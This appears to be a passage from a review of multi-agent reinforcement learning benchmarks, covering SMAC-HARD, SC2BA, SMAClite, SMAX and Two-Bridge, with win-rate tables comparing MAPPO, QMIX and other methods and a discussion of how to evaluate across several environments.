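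The two scripts call for opposite responses from a wounded Marine. It should fall back if the enemy shoots the nearest agent, but if the enemy shoots the weakest, it can step forward and draw fire while its teammates attack. Agents facing the mixture of scripts have to work out which one they are fighting before they choose a response.

However, the mixture alone does not explain scores this low. A team that always played the right response to one script would win nearly all its battles against that script, and so about half its battles overall, even if it lost every battle against the other. Both methods did worse than this, so training against two enemies at once evidently made it harder to learn even one of the two responses.

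The full benchmark has three features.

- **Edited scripts.** Users can write the enemy's behaviour in Python instead of in Blizzard's map editor. Deng and colleagues produced their scripts with large language models: one planned a strategy for each side, others turned the plans into code, and another suggested improvements after simulated battles.
- **Random mixtures.** The environment draws one script for each battle, by default with equal probabilities.
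- **Self-play.** The enemy units can receive the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards as the agents, so a second learning team can control them. The paper offers this as an interface and reports no self-play experiments.

Deng and colleagues trained five methods on all 23 maps in the SMAC repository, with five seeds and default settings. One method, LDSA, learns to divide a task into subtasks and assigns agents to them. The table averages the published win rates over these maps. The last column is for teams that trained for 10 million steps against SMAC's default script and were then tested against the new mixture, which they had not faced before.

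| Method | Default script, 2 million steps | Mixture, 2 million steps | Mixture, 10 million steps | Trained on default, tested on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDSA | 87 | 40 | 59 | – |
| QMIX | 78 | 38 | 58 | 12 |
| MAPPO | 76 | 42 | 57 | 11 |
| HAPPO | 73 | 26 | 37 | 5 |
| QPLEX | 65 | 31 | 33 | 8 |

*Average win rates in percent.*

After 2 million steps, every method's average against the mixture was roughly half its average against the default script. The gaps between the top methods were also smaller. LDSA led QMIX by nine points against the default script and by only one point against the mixture after 10 million steps.

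The averages hide large differences between maps. The next table shows QMIX's results on seven of them.

| Map | Default script, 2 million steps | Mixture, 2 million steps | Mixture, 10 million steps | Trained on default, tested on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 99 | 2 | 76 | 0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95 | 36 | 68 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99 | 88 | 99 | 34 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 99 | 44 | 79 | 75 |
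| 3s_vs_5z | 78 | 21 | 34 | 53 |
| MMM2 | 79 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

*Win rates in percent.*

On 2m_vs_1z, all five methods won at least 98% of battles against the default script but none against SMAC-HARD's new scripts, which make the Zealot keep chasing the same Marine. The scores do not show whether a perfect team could win, so some of SMAC-HARD's difficulty may be impossible to overcome.

Some scores also fell with more training. QPLEX won 99.6% of its battles against the mixture on 3m after 2 million steps but only 4.4% after 10 million, and HAPPO fell from 99% to 0% on bane_vs_bane. These teams had learned to beat the new enemies and then lost the skill, so a low score can reflect unstable training rather than a difficult opponent.

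### Agents that meet unfamiliar scripts

Deng and colleagues call the test in the last column a black-box evaluation because the agents never train against the new scripts. All four methods they tested scored zero on 12 of the 23 maps, including 25m, MMM and 2s_vs_1sc, three maps that most methods had mastered against the default script. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned opportunistic tactics suited to one opponent.

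The Stalker maps are the main exception. MAPPO won 41% of its battles on 3s_vs_3z, 45% on 3s_vs_4z and 54% on 3s_vs_5z, and QPLEX's win rate rose from 36% to 86% across the same maps. Deng and colleagues explain that three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively but have to kite five, and kiting works whichever Stalker the Zealots chase. But QMIX did best on the middle map, and HAPPO won only on the easiest one.

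On 3s_vs_5z, teams trained on the default script even won more often against the mixture than teams trained on the mixture for just as long. QMIX won 53% after training on the default script and 34% after training on the mixture, while QPLEX won 86% and 50%. Training on the default script may have worked better because it let agents learn to kite before they had to cope with varied opponents.

The many zeros should be interpreted more cautiously. For SMAC-HARD, Deng and colleagues changed the enemy's targeting, but they also converted the maps to two players and rewrote the part of the environment that sends orders to the game. They report no control in which the trained teams fight the old script in the new environment, so we can't tell how much of the collapse came from the new tactics and how much from the new software.

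Other researchers have started to use SMAC-HARD, but usually on only a few maps, so the problem of selective map choice has carried over to the new benchmark. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mixed opponents on 2s3z, 3s_vs_5z and 5m_vs_6m, and *MARPO* (2025) tests on a subset of SMAC-HARD alongside the original SMAC.

### Learned teams against learned teams

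A scripted opponent does not adapt to what the agents learn, even if its script is varied. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) modified SMAC's 3m and 3s5z scenarios so that both armies could learn at once. In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a larger benchmark called the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA).

SC2BA has two modes. In the paired mode, two algorithms each control an army, and both keep learning for 10 million steps. In the mixed mode, one algorithm trains for 2 million steps against eight fixed learned teams and the built-in AI. The environment picks one of these opponents at random for each battle.

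Li and colleagues also changed the rules to make the contest fair. The two armies start in mirrored positions and receive observations from the same point of view. The reward penalises a team for its own losses and both teams for a draw, so neither gains by avoiding the fight.

They tested QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, QTRAN, IQL, COMA, FOP and DOP, with five runs each. The last three adjust their policies directly, and DOP trains its critic on both old and new battles. In the paired mode on seven maps with equal armies, DOP led on four maps for most of training and QMIX led on two. At the end, DOP and QMIX were about level on 8m and 2s3z, but DOP was far ahead on MMM and 25m. QMIX, VDN and QPLEX improved steadily and performed about equally well overall.

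In the 2019 ranking, by contrast, QMIX was clearly ahead of VDN, and COMA, the only policy-based method, came last. DOP was not in that experiment, so its lead does not reverse the earlier result. The newer comparison omits MAPPO and IPPO, the strongest policy-based methods on SMAC, so DOP may not be the best policy-based method.

A win rate also means something different in the paired mode, because it depends on which algorithms are compared. Every win for one team is a loss for the other, so the average over all pairings can't exceed 50%. Adding a weak algorithm raises the others' scores. A method that scores 60% against one set of opponents might score 45% against another without playing any differently.

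On 5m_vs_6m, Li and colleagues gave the six Marines to COMA, the weakest method on the equal maps, and had each algorithm control the five. Almost all of the five-Marine teams failed, including DOP's. Against the default script, however, QMIX wins most battles on this map with five Marines. The script therefore seems to waste much of the advantage of a sixth Marine, which even a weak method like COMA can use.

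In the mixed mode, scores rose more steadily because the opponents did not change. DOP's average over ten maps reached about 80%, but no method won more than half its battles on 5m_vs_6m.

To see whether this training produces better teams, Li and colleagues then tested DOP and QMIX teams trained on the mixture against the built-in AI. On 8m, 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, these teams learned to win sooner than teams trained against the built-in AI alone. This is weak evidence that they can handle unfamiliar enemies, because the built-in AI was one of the nine opponents in the mixture.

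In a broader test, teams from each SC2BA mode fought teams that had trained only against the built-in AI. The SC2BA teams won more often, and the paired-mode teams did slightly better than the mixed-mode teams. The mixed-mode teams may have had an advantage, because their training opponents probably included teams similar to those they faced in the test. The paired-mode teams did not have this advantage, although they trained for five times as many steps.

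### Whom to evaluate against

There was a good reason to give SMAC a fixed enemy. Samvelyan and colleagues argued that researchers have to choose which opponents to test against when players have different goals, and that cooperative problems avoid this difficulty. With one script, everyone faces the same enemy. The enemy also counts as part of the environment, so the battle remains a Dec-POMDP and a change in score must come from the agents' side.

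A SMAC win rate measures how well a team has adapted to the scripted opponent. A team that has learned to wait for Zealots at an empty starting point gets the same credit as one that has learned to focus its fire. Comparisons between methods are fair because every method faces the same opponent, but they may reward the method that first finds a flaw in the script.

A random mixture of scripts keeps most of the advantages of a single script. The environment chooses the script at the start of the battle and keeps it as a hidden part of the state, so the task is still purely cooperative. Agents also have a reason to infer which script they face, since an agent that notices whom the enemy is shooting may learn something its teammates need. Researchers would have to agree on the scripts and publish them, because a score against one mixture is weak evidence of performance against another.

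SMAX instead improves the script itself. Each enemy unit finds and attacks agents using only what it can see. *JaxMARL* points out that agents could copy this behaviour exactly, so a 50% win rate is always possible in principle. This makes 50% a useful benchmark when the armies are equal, because a team that scores below it has failed to match a known rule. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) considers SMAX better suited to self-play than SMAC. But the default enemy is still a fixed script. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), which uses SMAX, describes it as a hand-coded rule that attacks the nearest visible opponent.

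When opponents keep learning, a team's score depends on which algorithm controls the enemy, how well its creators tuned it and how long it has trained. SMAC avoids this problem by using a scripted opponent. With learning opponents, team A may also beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, in which case no single ranking exists.

One workable compromise is to freeze a set of learned opponents and hold some back for the final test. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) did this in *SLICR* by extending SMAC-HARD with teams trained by VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. They tested their own method and LIAM, an older method that infers an opponent's behaviour from an agent's own observations, on 3m, 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z with ten seeds.

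On 3s_vs_3z, with a separate agent controlling each Stalker, LIAM won about 60% of battles against opponents it had trained with and about 10% against new ones. SLICR won 100% and about 80%, respectively. Testing only against familiar opponents would have made LIAM look much stronger than it was.

SLICR's agents also try to identify the enemy's strategy and respond to it, but this seems to matter little on these maps. A simpler version that learned one policy for all opponents won 87%, 92% and 87% of its battles against new enemies on the three maps, compared with 89%, 98% and 86% for the adaptive version. SLICR's advantage over LIAM probably comes more from its reward, which Rafieioskouei and colleagues derive from a formal description of the goal. The new opponents came from the same few algorithms as the familiar ones, so they may play in similar ways. The three maps are also easy, so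 it is unclear whether a single policy would be enough on a map such as 5m_vs_6m.

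## What results on one game show about a method in general

Random armies and less predictable enemies make a SMAC battle harder to memorise, but the battle is still the same kind of task. The agents have trained together, share one reward and fight one short battle. They choose from a fixed list of actions and earn points for almost every hit. A method may do well because it suits these conditions, and win rates on more StarCraft maps can't show whether that is the reason.

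### Skills that SMAC leaves untested

| Feature of every SMAC battle | Skill it leaves untested | Environments that test the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates train together | Working with unfamiliar partners | Hanabi, Overcooked |
| All agents receive the same reward | Negotiation and mixed motives | Coin Game, STORM |
| Agents have no way to send messages | Deliberate communication | Hanabi, Switch Riddle |
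| Agents pick from a list of actions | Continuous control | MABrax |
| Armies start close together and fight briefly | Pursuing distant objectives | Two-Bridge |
| Nearly every hit earns reward | Finding a rare reward | Multi-Robot Warehouse |
| Hits add up even if they land at different times | Acting at exactly the same moment | Level-Based Foraging |

SMAC agents fight only beside the teammates they trained with, so shared habits work as well as an ability to interpret a stranger's behaviour. Researchers test that ability through zero-shot coordination, which pairs agents with partners they have not trained with. *JaxMARL* recommends at least two environments for this. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. In Overcooked, two cooks must divide the work of making soup.

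SMAC agents also have nothing to negotiate, because no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. In Coin Game, by contrast, a red and a blue player each earn 1 point for any coin they take, but lose 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. If both ignore colour, the player who takes a coin gains 1 point and the other loses 1 on average, so both average zero. Both would do better if they left each other's coins alone, but each can earn a point by taking one.

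Without messages, a SMAC agent can inform its teammates only through its movements and attacks. Switch Riddle isolates communication. Prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can signal only by switching a light on or off. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited.

Agents in SMAC can move in only four directions. In MABrax, several agents control one simulated body, each moving some of its joints by continuous amounts.

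SMAC's dense reward also makes exploration easier. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Multi-Robot Warehouse, where robots earn a reward only after finding and delivering a requested shelf. In Level-Based Foraging, some food is too heavy for one agent, so several have to lift it in the same step, whereas a Marine in SMAC that fires one step after its teammates still does full damage.

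*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) points out that SMAC also rewards skills that many cooperative jobs do not need, such as surviving enemy attacks. These limits matter when a paper presents a higher win rate as evidence of better cooperation in general, but not when the goal is only to win StarCraft battles. Running the same methods on other tasks tests the general claim directly.

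### MAPPO and QMIX on a football pitch

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and QMIX on three benchmarks. The two methods' win rates differed by at most five percentage points on 16 of the 23 SMAC maps. The researchers then trained both methods on drills from Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which a team tries to score against scripted opponents. Their results table also includes CDS, the method from *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that rewards agents for behaving differently from one another.

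| Drill | MAPPO | QMIX | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| Counterattack, easy | 88 | 16 | 63 |
| Counterattack, hard | 77 | 3 | 58 |
| Corner kick | 66 | 16 | 4 |
| Pass and shoot | 95 | 8 | 94 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 77 | 8 | 62 |

*Success rates in percent, averaged over six seeds.*

A reader who knew only the SMAC results would not have predicted this gap. Yet football is fairly similar to SMAC, as both have a scripted opponent, a shared dense reward and teammates that train together.

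Every football agent observes the complete state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method here, and global information can't explain MAPPO's lead. Value decomposition itself isn't the obstacle either, because CDS nearly matched MAPPO on the pass-and-shoot drill. CDS builds on QPLEX, which also combines one value per agent into a team value.

Tuning may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues tried the same number of settings for both methods, but on SMAC's 6h_vs_8z that approach had missed settings that suit QMIX, and their football search may have missed good ones too. Until someone retunes QMIX on the same drills, the result shows that MAPPO was much easier to get working on football, but not that QMIX can't learn it.

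Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO and QMIX performed about equally well on three tasks in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple two-dimensional navigation and communication games.

Yu and colleagues also ran MAPPO and IPPO on Hanabi, where MAPPO's use of global information in training seemed to help with five players but not with two. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9. With five, IPPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0. On SMAC, global information made a large difference only on 27m_vs_30m, so SMAC results alone would suggest that agents hardly need it in training.

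### An earlier comparison on 25 tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine methods on two small matrix games and four larger environments. On five SMAC maps, MAPPO and QMIX earned similar rewards, never more than about 2 points apart on a scale of roughly 20. On the three warehouse tasks, MAPPO scored 49.4, 27.0 and 21.2, while QMIX scored 0.3 or less on each. QMIX did better on a particle task in which agents chase prey, scoring 31.2 to MAPPO's 18.5.

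The researchers tuned each method on one task per environment and reused the settings on the others. For SMAC they chose 3s5z, which shows little about the settings corridor needs. They also gave MAPPO ten times as many training steps as QMIX because MAPPO cannot reuse old experience. On the warehouse tasks, this meant 40 million steps for MAPPO and 4 million for QMIX.

QMIX might therefore have failed in the warehouse only because it trained too briefly. The 2025 experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues make this less likely. They trained every method for 40 million steps on three harder warehouse tasks, and QMIX still scored almost nothing on all three, while MAPPO scored between 2.9 and 17.1.

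Papoudakis and colleagues ranked methods by reward rather than by win rate, which can be misleading on SMAC. Independent Q-learning came first on 3s_vs_5z with 21.15 points, above the nominal maximum of 20, probably because shields regenerate. The method with the highest reward on that map may therefore not have won most often.

### New comparisons without an enemy

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested 11 methods with five seeds on 21 tasks, none of which has an opposing team. In three of the games, the agents receive images instead of lists of numbers. The table shows the scores of MAPPO and QMIX on eight tasks. Each row has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

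| Task | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, three agents | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, 30 × 30 grid, seven agents | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Warehouse, smallest size, four robots | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 280 | 0 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 0.3 | 300 |
| Pressure Plate, six agents | −494 | −3,462 |
| Cooperative Pong | 13 | 200 |
| Entombed Cooperative, a maze game | 6.6 | 8.0 |

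The ranking of methods changes even between two Overcooked kitchens with the same rules. But QMIX's score of 300 points in Asymmetric Advantages has a margin of ±300, so its runs must have varied widely.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that methods based on value decomposition tend to get worse as the number of agents grows. But on SMAC's 27m_vs_30m scenario, which has 27 agents, Hu and colleagues' version of QMIX, a value decomposition method, won every test battle. SMAC's dense reward may hide the weakness, since each Marine earns the team points as soon as it hits an enemy.

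The study also included methods that had topped SMAC rankings by improving exploration. Two of them, EMC and MASER, had done well on SMAC with sparse rewards but mostly failed on the new tasks. MASER scored 0.01 or less on all seven foraging tasks. MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, was the best method on the three largest foraging tasks, although it had earned only 9.0 points on corridor and 6.7 on 3s_vs_5z in the earlier comparison. A researcher who chose methods by SMAC scores would probably have dropped it.

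Papadopoulos and colleagues did not run SMAC themselves, so their claim that a ranking changed relies on comparing their results with other groups'. They took the newer methods' settings from the original papers, where researchers had mostly tuned them for SMAC or football. Some failures may come from settings that don't carry over rather than from the methods themselves. They defend this choice by reporting that preliminary tests showed no significant differences.

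HAPPO was also at a disadvantage because it was the only method whose agents did not share one network. Removing this sharing had cut MAPPO's win rate by more than 70 points on some SMAC maps. HAPPO scored zero on six of the seven foraging tasks, but it beat MAPPO on two of the three warehouse tasks.

Together, the three studies compared MAPPO with QMIX on seven kinds of task outside StarCraft, not counting the matrix games. MAPPO led clearly on football, the warehouse and the large foraging grids, and QMIX led clearly on Cooperative Pong and the chase. The two methods' tie on SMAC predicted none of these results. Seven kinds are too few to show which features of a task favour which method, especially since the studies used different settings, training lengths and scores.

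### SMAClite and SMAX: SMAC without StarCraft II

Some alternatives keep the task largely unchanged but do not run on StarCraft II, a closed-source commercial game that needs a download of about 3.7 gigabytes and takes up most of the computing time and memory.

Michalski and colleagues wrote SMAClite to need fewer computing resources than SMAC and be easier to change. Researchers define units and maps in plain text files instead of in Blizzard's map editor. SMAClite uses about 100 megabytes of memory, compared with 600 for SMAC. The pure Python version is 38% slower than SMAC on 3s5z and more than six times slower on corridor. With an optional C++ component, SMAClite takes 17% to 51% less time per step than SMAC.

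Michalski and colleagues report that nine methods rank in largely the same order on SMAClite as in Papoudakis and colleagues' SMAC results. On MMM2, for instance, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX are the best three in both. One exception is 2s_vs_1sc, where QMIX was the best method in SMAClite, with about 15 points, but four other methods beat it in SMAC and came close to 20.

Michalski and colleagues suggest that SMAClite makes this map harder because its attacks are instant. In StarCraft II, the Spine Crawler takes almost a quarter of a second to strike, which gives a Stalker time to step away. Training length may also have affected the order, since every method trained for 4 million steps in SMAClite, while the four that beat QMIX on SMAC trained for 40 million. Agents trained in SMAClite also lost much of their score when they were moved into SMAC, so a similar ranking of methods does not mean the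 trained teams are interchangeable.

SMAX, the version in *JaxMARL*, gains far more speed by running on graphics processors. With random actions on 2s3z, one copy of SMAC runs at 83 steps per second, and 10,000 parallel copies of SMAX run at 2.7 million. At those speeds, ten million steps would take about 33 hours in SMAC and 4 seconds in SMAX. Training speeds up less because updating the networks also takes time. A single IPPO run is up to 31 times faster in SMAX.

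The speed comes with changes to the game:

- SMAX has no Medivacs, Colossi or Banelings, and its scenario list includes only eight of SMAC's 14 maps. Corridor and MMM2 are among the missing ones.
- Protoss units have extra health instead of shields. *JaxMARL* argues that shields would rarely recharge during a battle, because a unit first has to avoid combat for ten seconds. SMAC's own designers and Zawalski and colleagues saw agents wait for exactly this.
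- Agents observe weapon cooldowns, which SMAC agents have to work out from memory.
- Winning is always worth half the total reward. On SMAC's 27m_vs_30m, by contrast, a team that acts at random earns about 10 of the 20 points.

*JaxMARL* states that SMAX and SMAC are different environments, though it finds some similarity between their training results. But on SMAX, MAPPO does significantly better than IPPO, while the first comparisons on SMAC and SMACv2 found the two methods nearly equal. A researcher testing whether agents benefit from global information in training could therefore get a different answer depending on the simulator.

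SMAX can also favour some methods for practical reasons. Q-learning methods such as QMIX store old battles, which fill up a graphics processor's memory. In *JaxMARL*'s tests, a training run on SMAX took 10 minutes with PPO and 60 with Q-learning. PPO also scored higher over 16 tasks from SMAX, Overcooked and the particle environment. But the comparison left out the two largest SMAX maps because the stored battles needed too much memory. These included 27m_vs_30m, one of QMIX's weaker maps in Yu and colleagues' tests.

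SMAX is flexible enough to allow new kinds of experiment. *MEAL* (2025) uses it to study agents that learn one task after another, drawing each five-unit army at random from six unit types. The paper reports about 60 million match-ups (6⁵ × 6⁵), but this counts the same army in a different order as a new one. Without the repeats there are 63,504 (252 × 252). Because many of these battles are too unbalanced for the win rate to mean much, *MEAL* measures the share of enemies killed. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) introduces another benchmark, which is built on the same software as SMAX and is for mixed teams and competitive play.

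### Two-Bridge: longer tasks with competing objectives

Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) object in *Two-Bridge* that every SMAC battle has a single objective and that the armies start too close together to need any search. A cliff splits their map, and units can cross it only by two bridges. Five Marines can win by reaching a beacon or by killing all the enemy Marines, and either one ends the episode. Starting positions vary, and an episode can last five minutes.

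The benchmark has nine versions, which combine three, five or eight enemies with a beacon that is closer than the enemies, farther away or at a similar distance. Panda and colleagues trained MAPPO, QMIX and MaskPPO, a version of PPO in which one agent controls all five Marines. Each method trained for 10 million steps on each version, with three seeds.

Win rates mostly stayed below 60% unless the beacon was close. Most failures were timeouts, in which a team achieved neither objective. The teams rarely won by fighting, even with five Marines against three. MAPPO wins nearly 90% of battles on SMAC's 5m_vs_6m, where the odds are much worse, so these teams probably had trouble reaching the enemy and committing to a fight, not aiming. However, the two experiments used different code and settings.

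Reaching the beacon earns a final reward of 25 and killing the enemies earns 10, so a preference for the beacon may only reflect the difference in reward. The map has a single unit type, the enemies stand still until provoked, and distance does not limit what agents can see. Two-Bridge adds longer tasks and a strategic choice, but it does not test reasoning about hidden information and still requires StarCraft II.

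### One shared benchmark or several

The strongest argument for SMAC is that, before it, each group tested its method on its own small problem. A common test also lets researchers find one another's mistakes. Hu and colleagues could show that new methods had beaten a poorly tuned QMIX because so many papers had run QMIX on the same maps.

SMAC's maps range from 2 to 27 agents, and some call for kiting while others depend on target choice or mixed armies. The alternatives to SMAC also have limits. Ellis and colleagues note that Hanabi has at most five players, that the football game is fully observable, and that most grid worlds offer much simpler observations.

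Computing time limits how many environments a group can test. Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 processor hours, almost 16 years on a single core, not counting the search for settings. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' warehouse experiments, MAPPO took 12 hours on average, QMIX almost two days and EMC 19 days. A small group that adds three environments may have to run fewer seeds on each, which makes every result noisier.

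Ellis and colleagues nevertheless recommend making evaluation on several benchmarks the norm where possible. About half of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed used only one benchmark and relied on its scenarios for variety. This does not protect against a flaw that all the scenarios share. Although SMAC's 14 maps look varied, each starts every battle from the same position, and adding more maps would not have exposed the problem.

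Limited computing time is also a weaker reason to test only on SMAC than it seems. The leading methods win nearly every battle on about half of the SMAC maps, so running those maps adds almost nothing to a comparison. A group could spend that time on a warehouse simulation or a card game instead, and SMAX reduces the computing time needed for the remaining battles.

Testing a method in several environments helps only if they differ in relevant ways. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests its exploration method on SMAX, the particle environment and VMAS, a set of simulated robot tasks. The variety was useful. In a task where agents squeeze through a narrow corridor, a simpler method that adds a bonus for exploring worked with a bonus weight of 0.1 but did worse with weights of 0.02 and 1. However, all three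 suites test teams that trained together and share a reward, so they don't show how the method would perform with unfamiliar partners or partners with different interests.

Averaging all the results into one number can hide what the extra environments show. *JaxMARL* recommends averaging within each environment first, so that one with many maps does not outweigh the others. This is fairer than pooling all the tasks, but a single number would still hide that MAPPO scored 280 in one kitchen and 0.3 in another.

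Tuning a method's hyperparameters separately for each environment shows how well it can perform when someone has time to adjust it, while keeping the same hyperparameters throughout shows how well it works on an unfamiliar problem. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so researchers should report which they ran.
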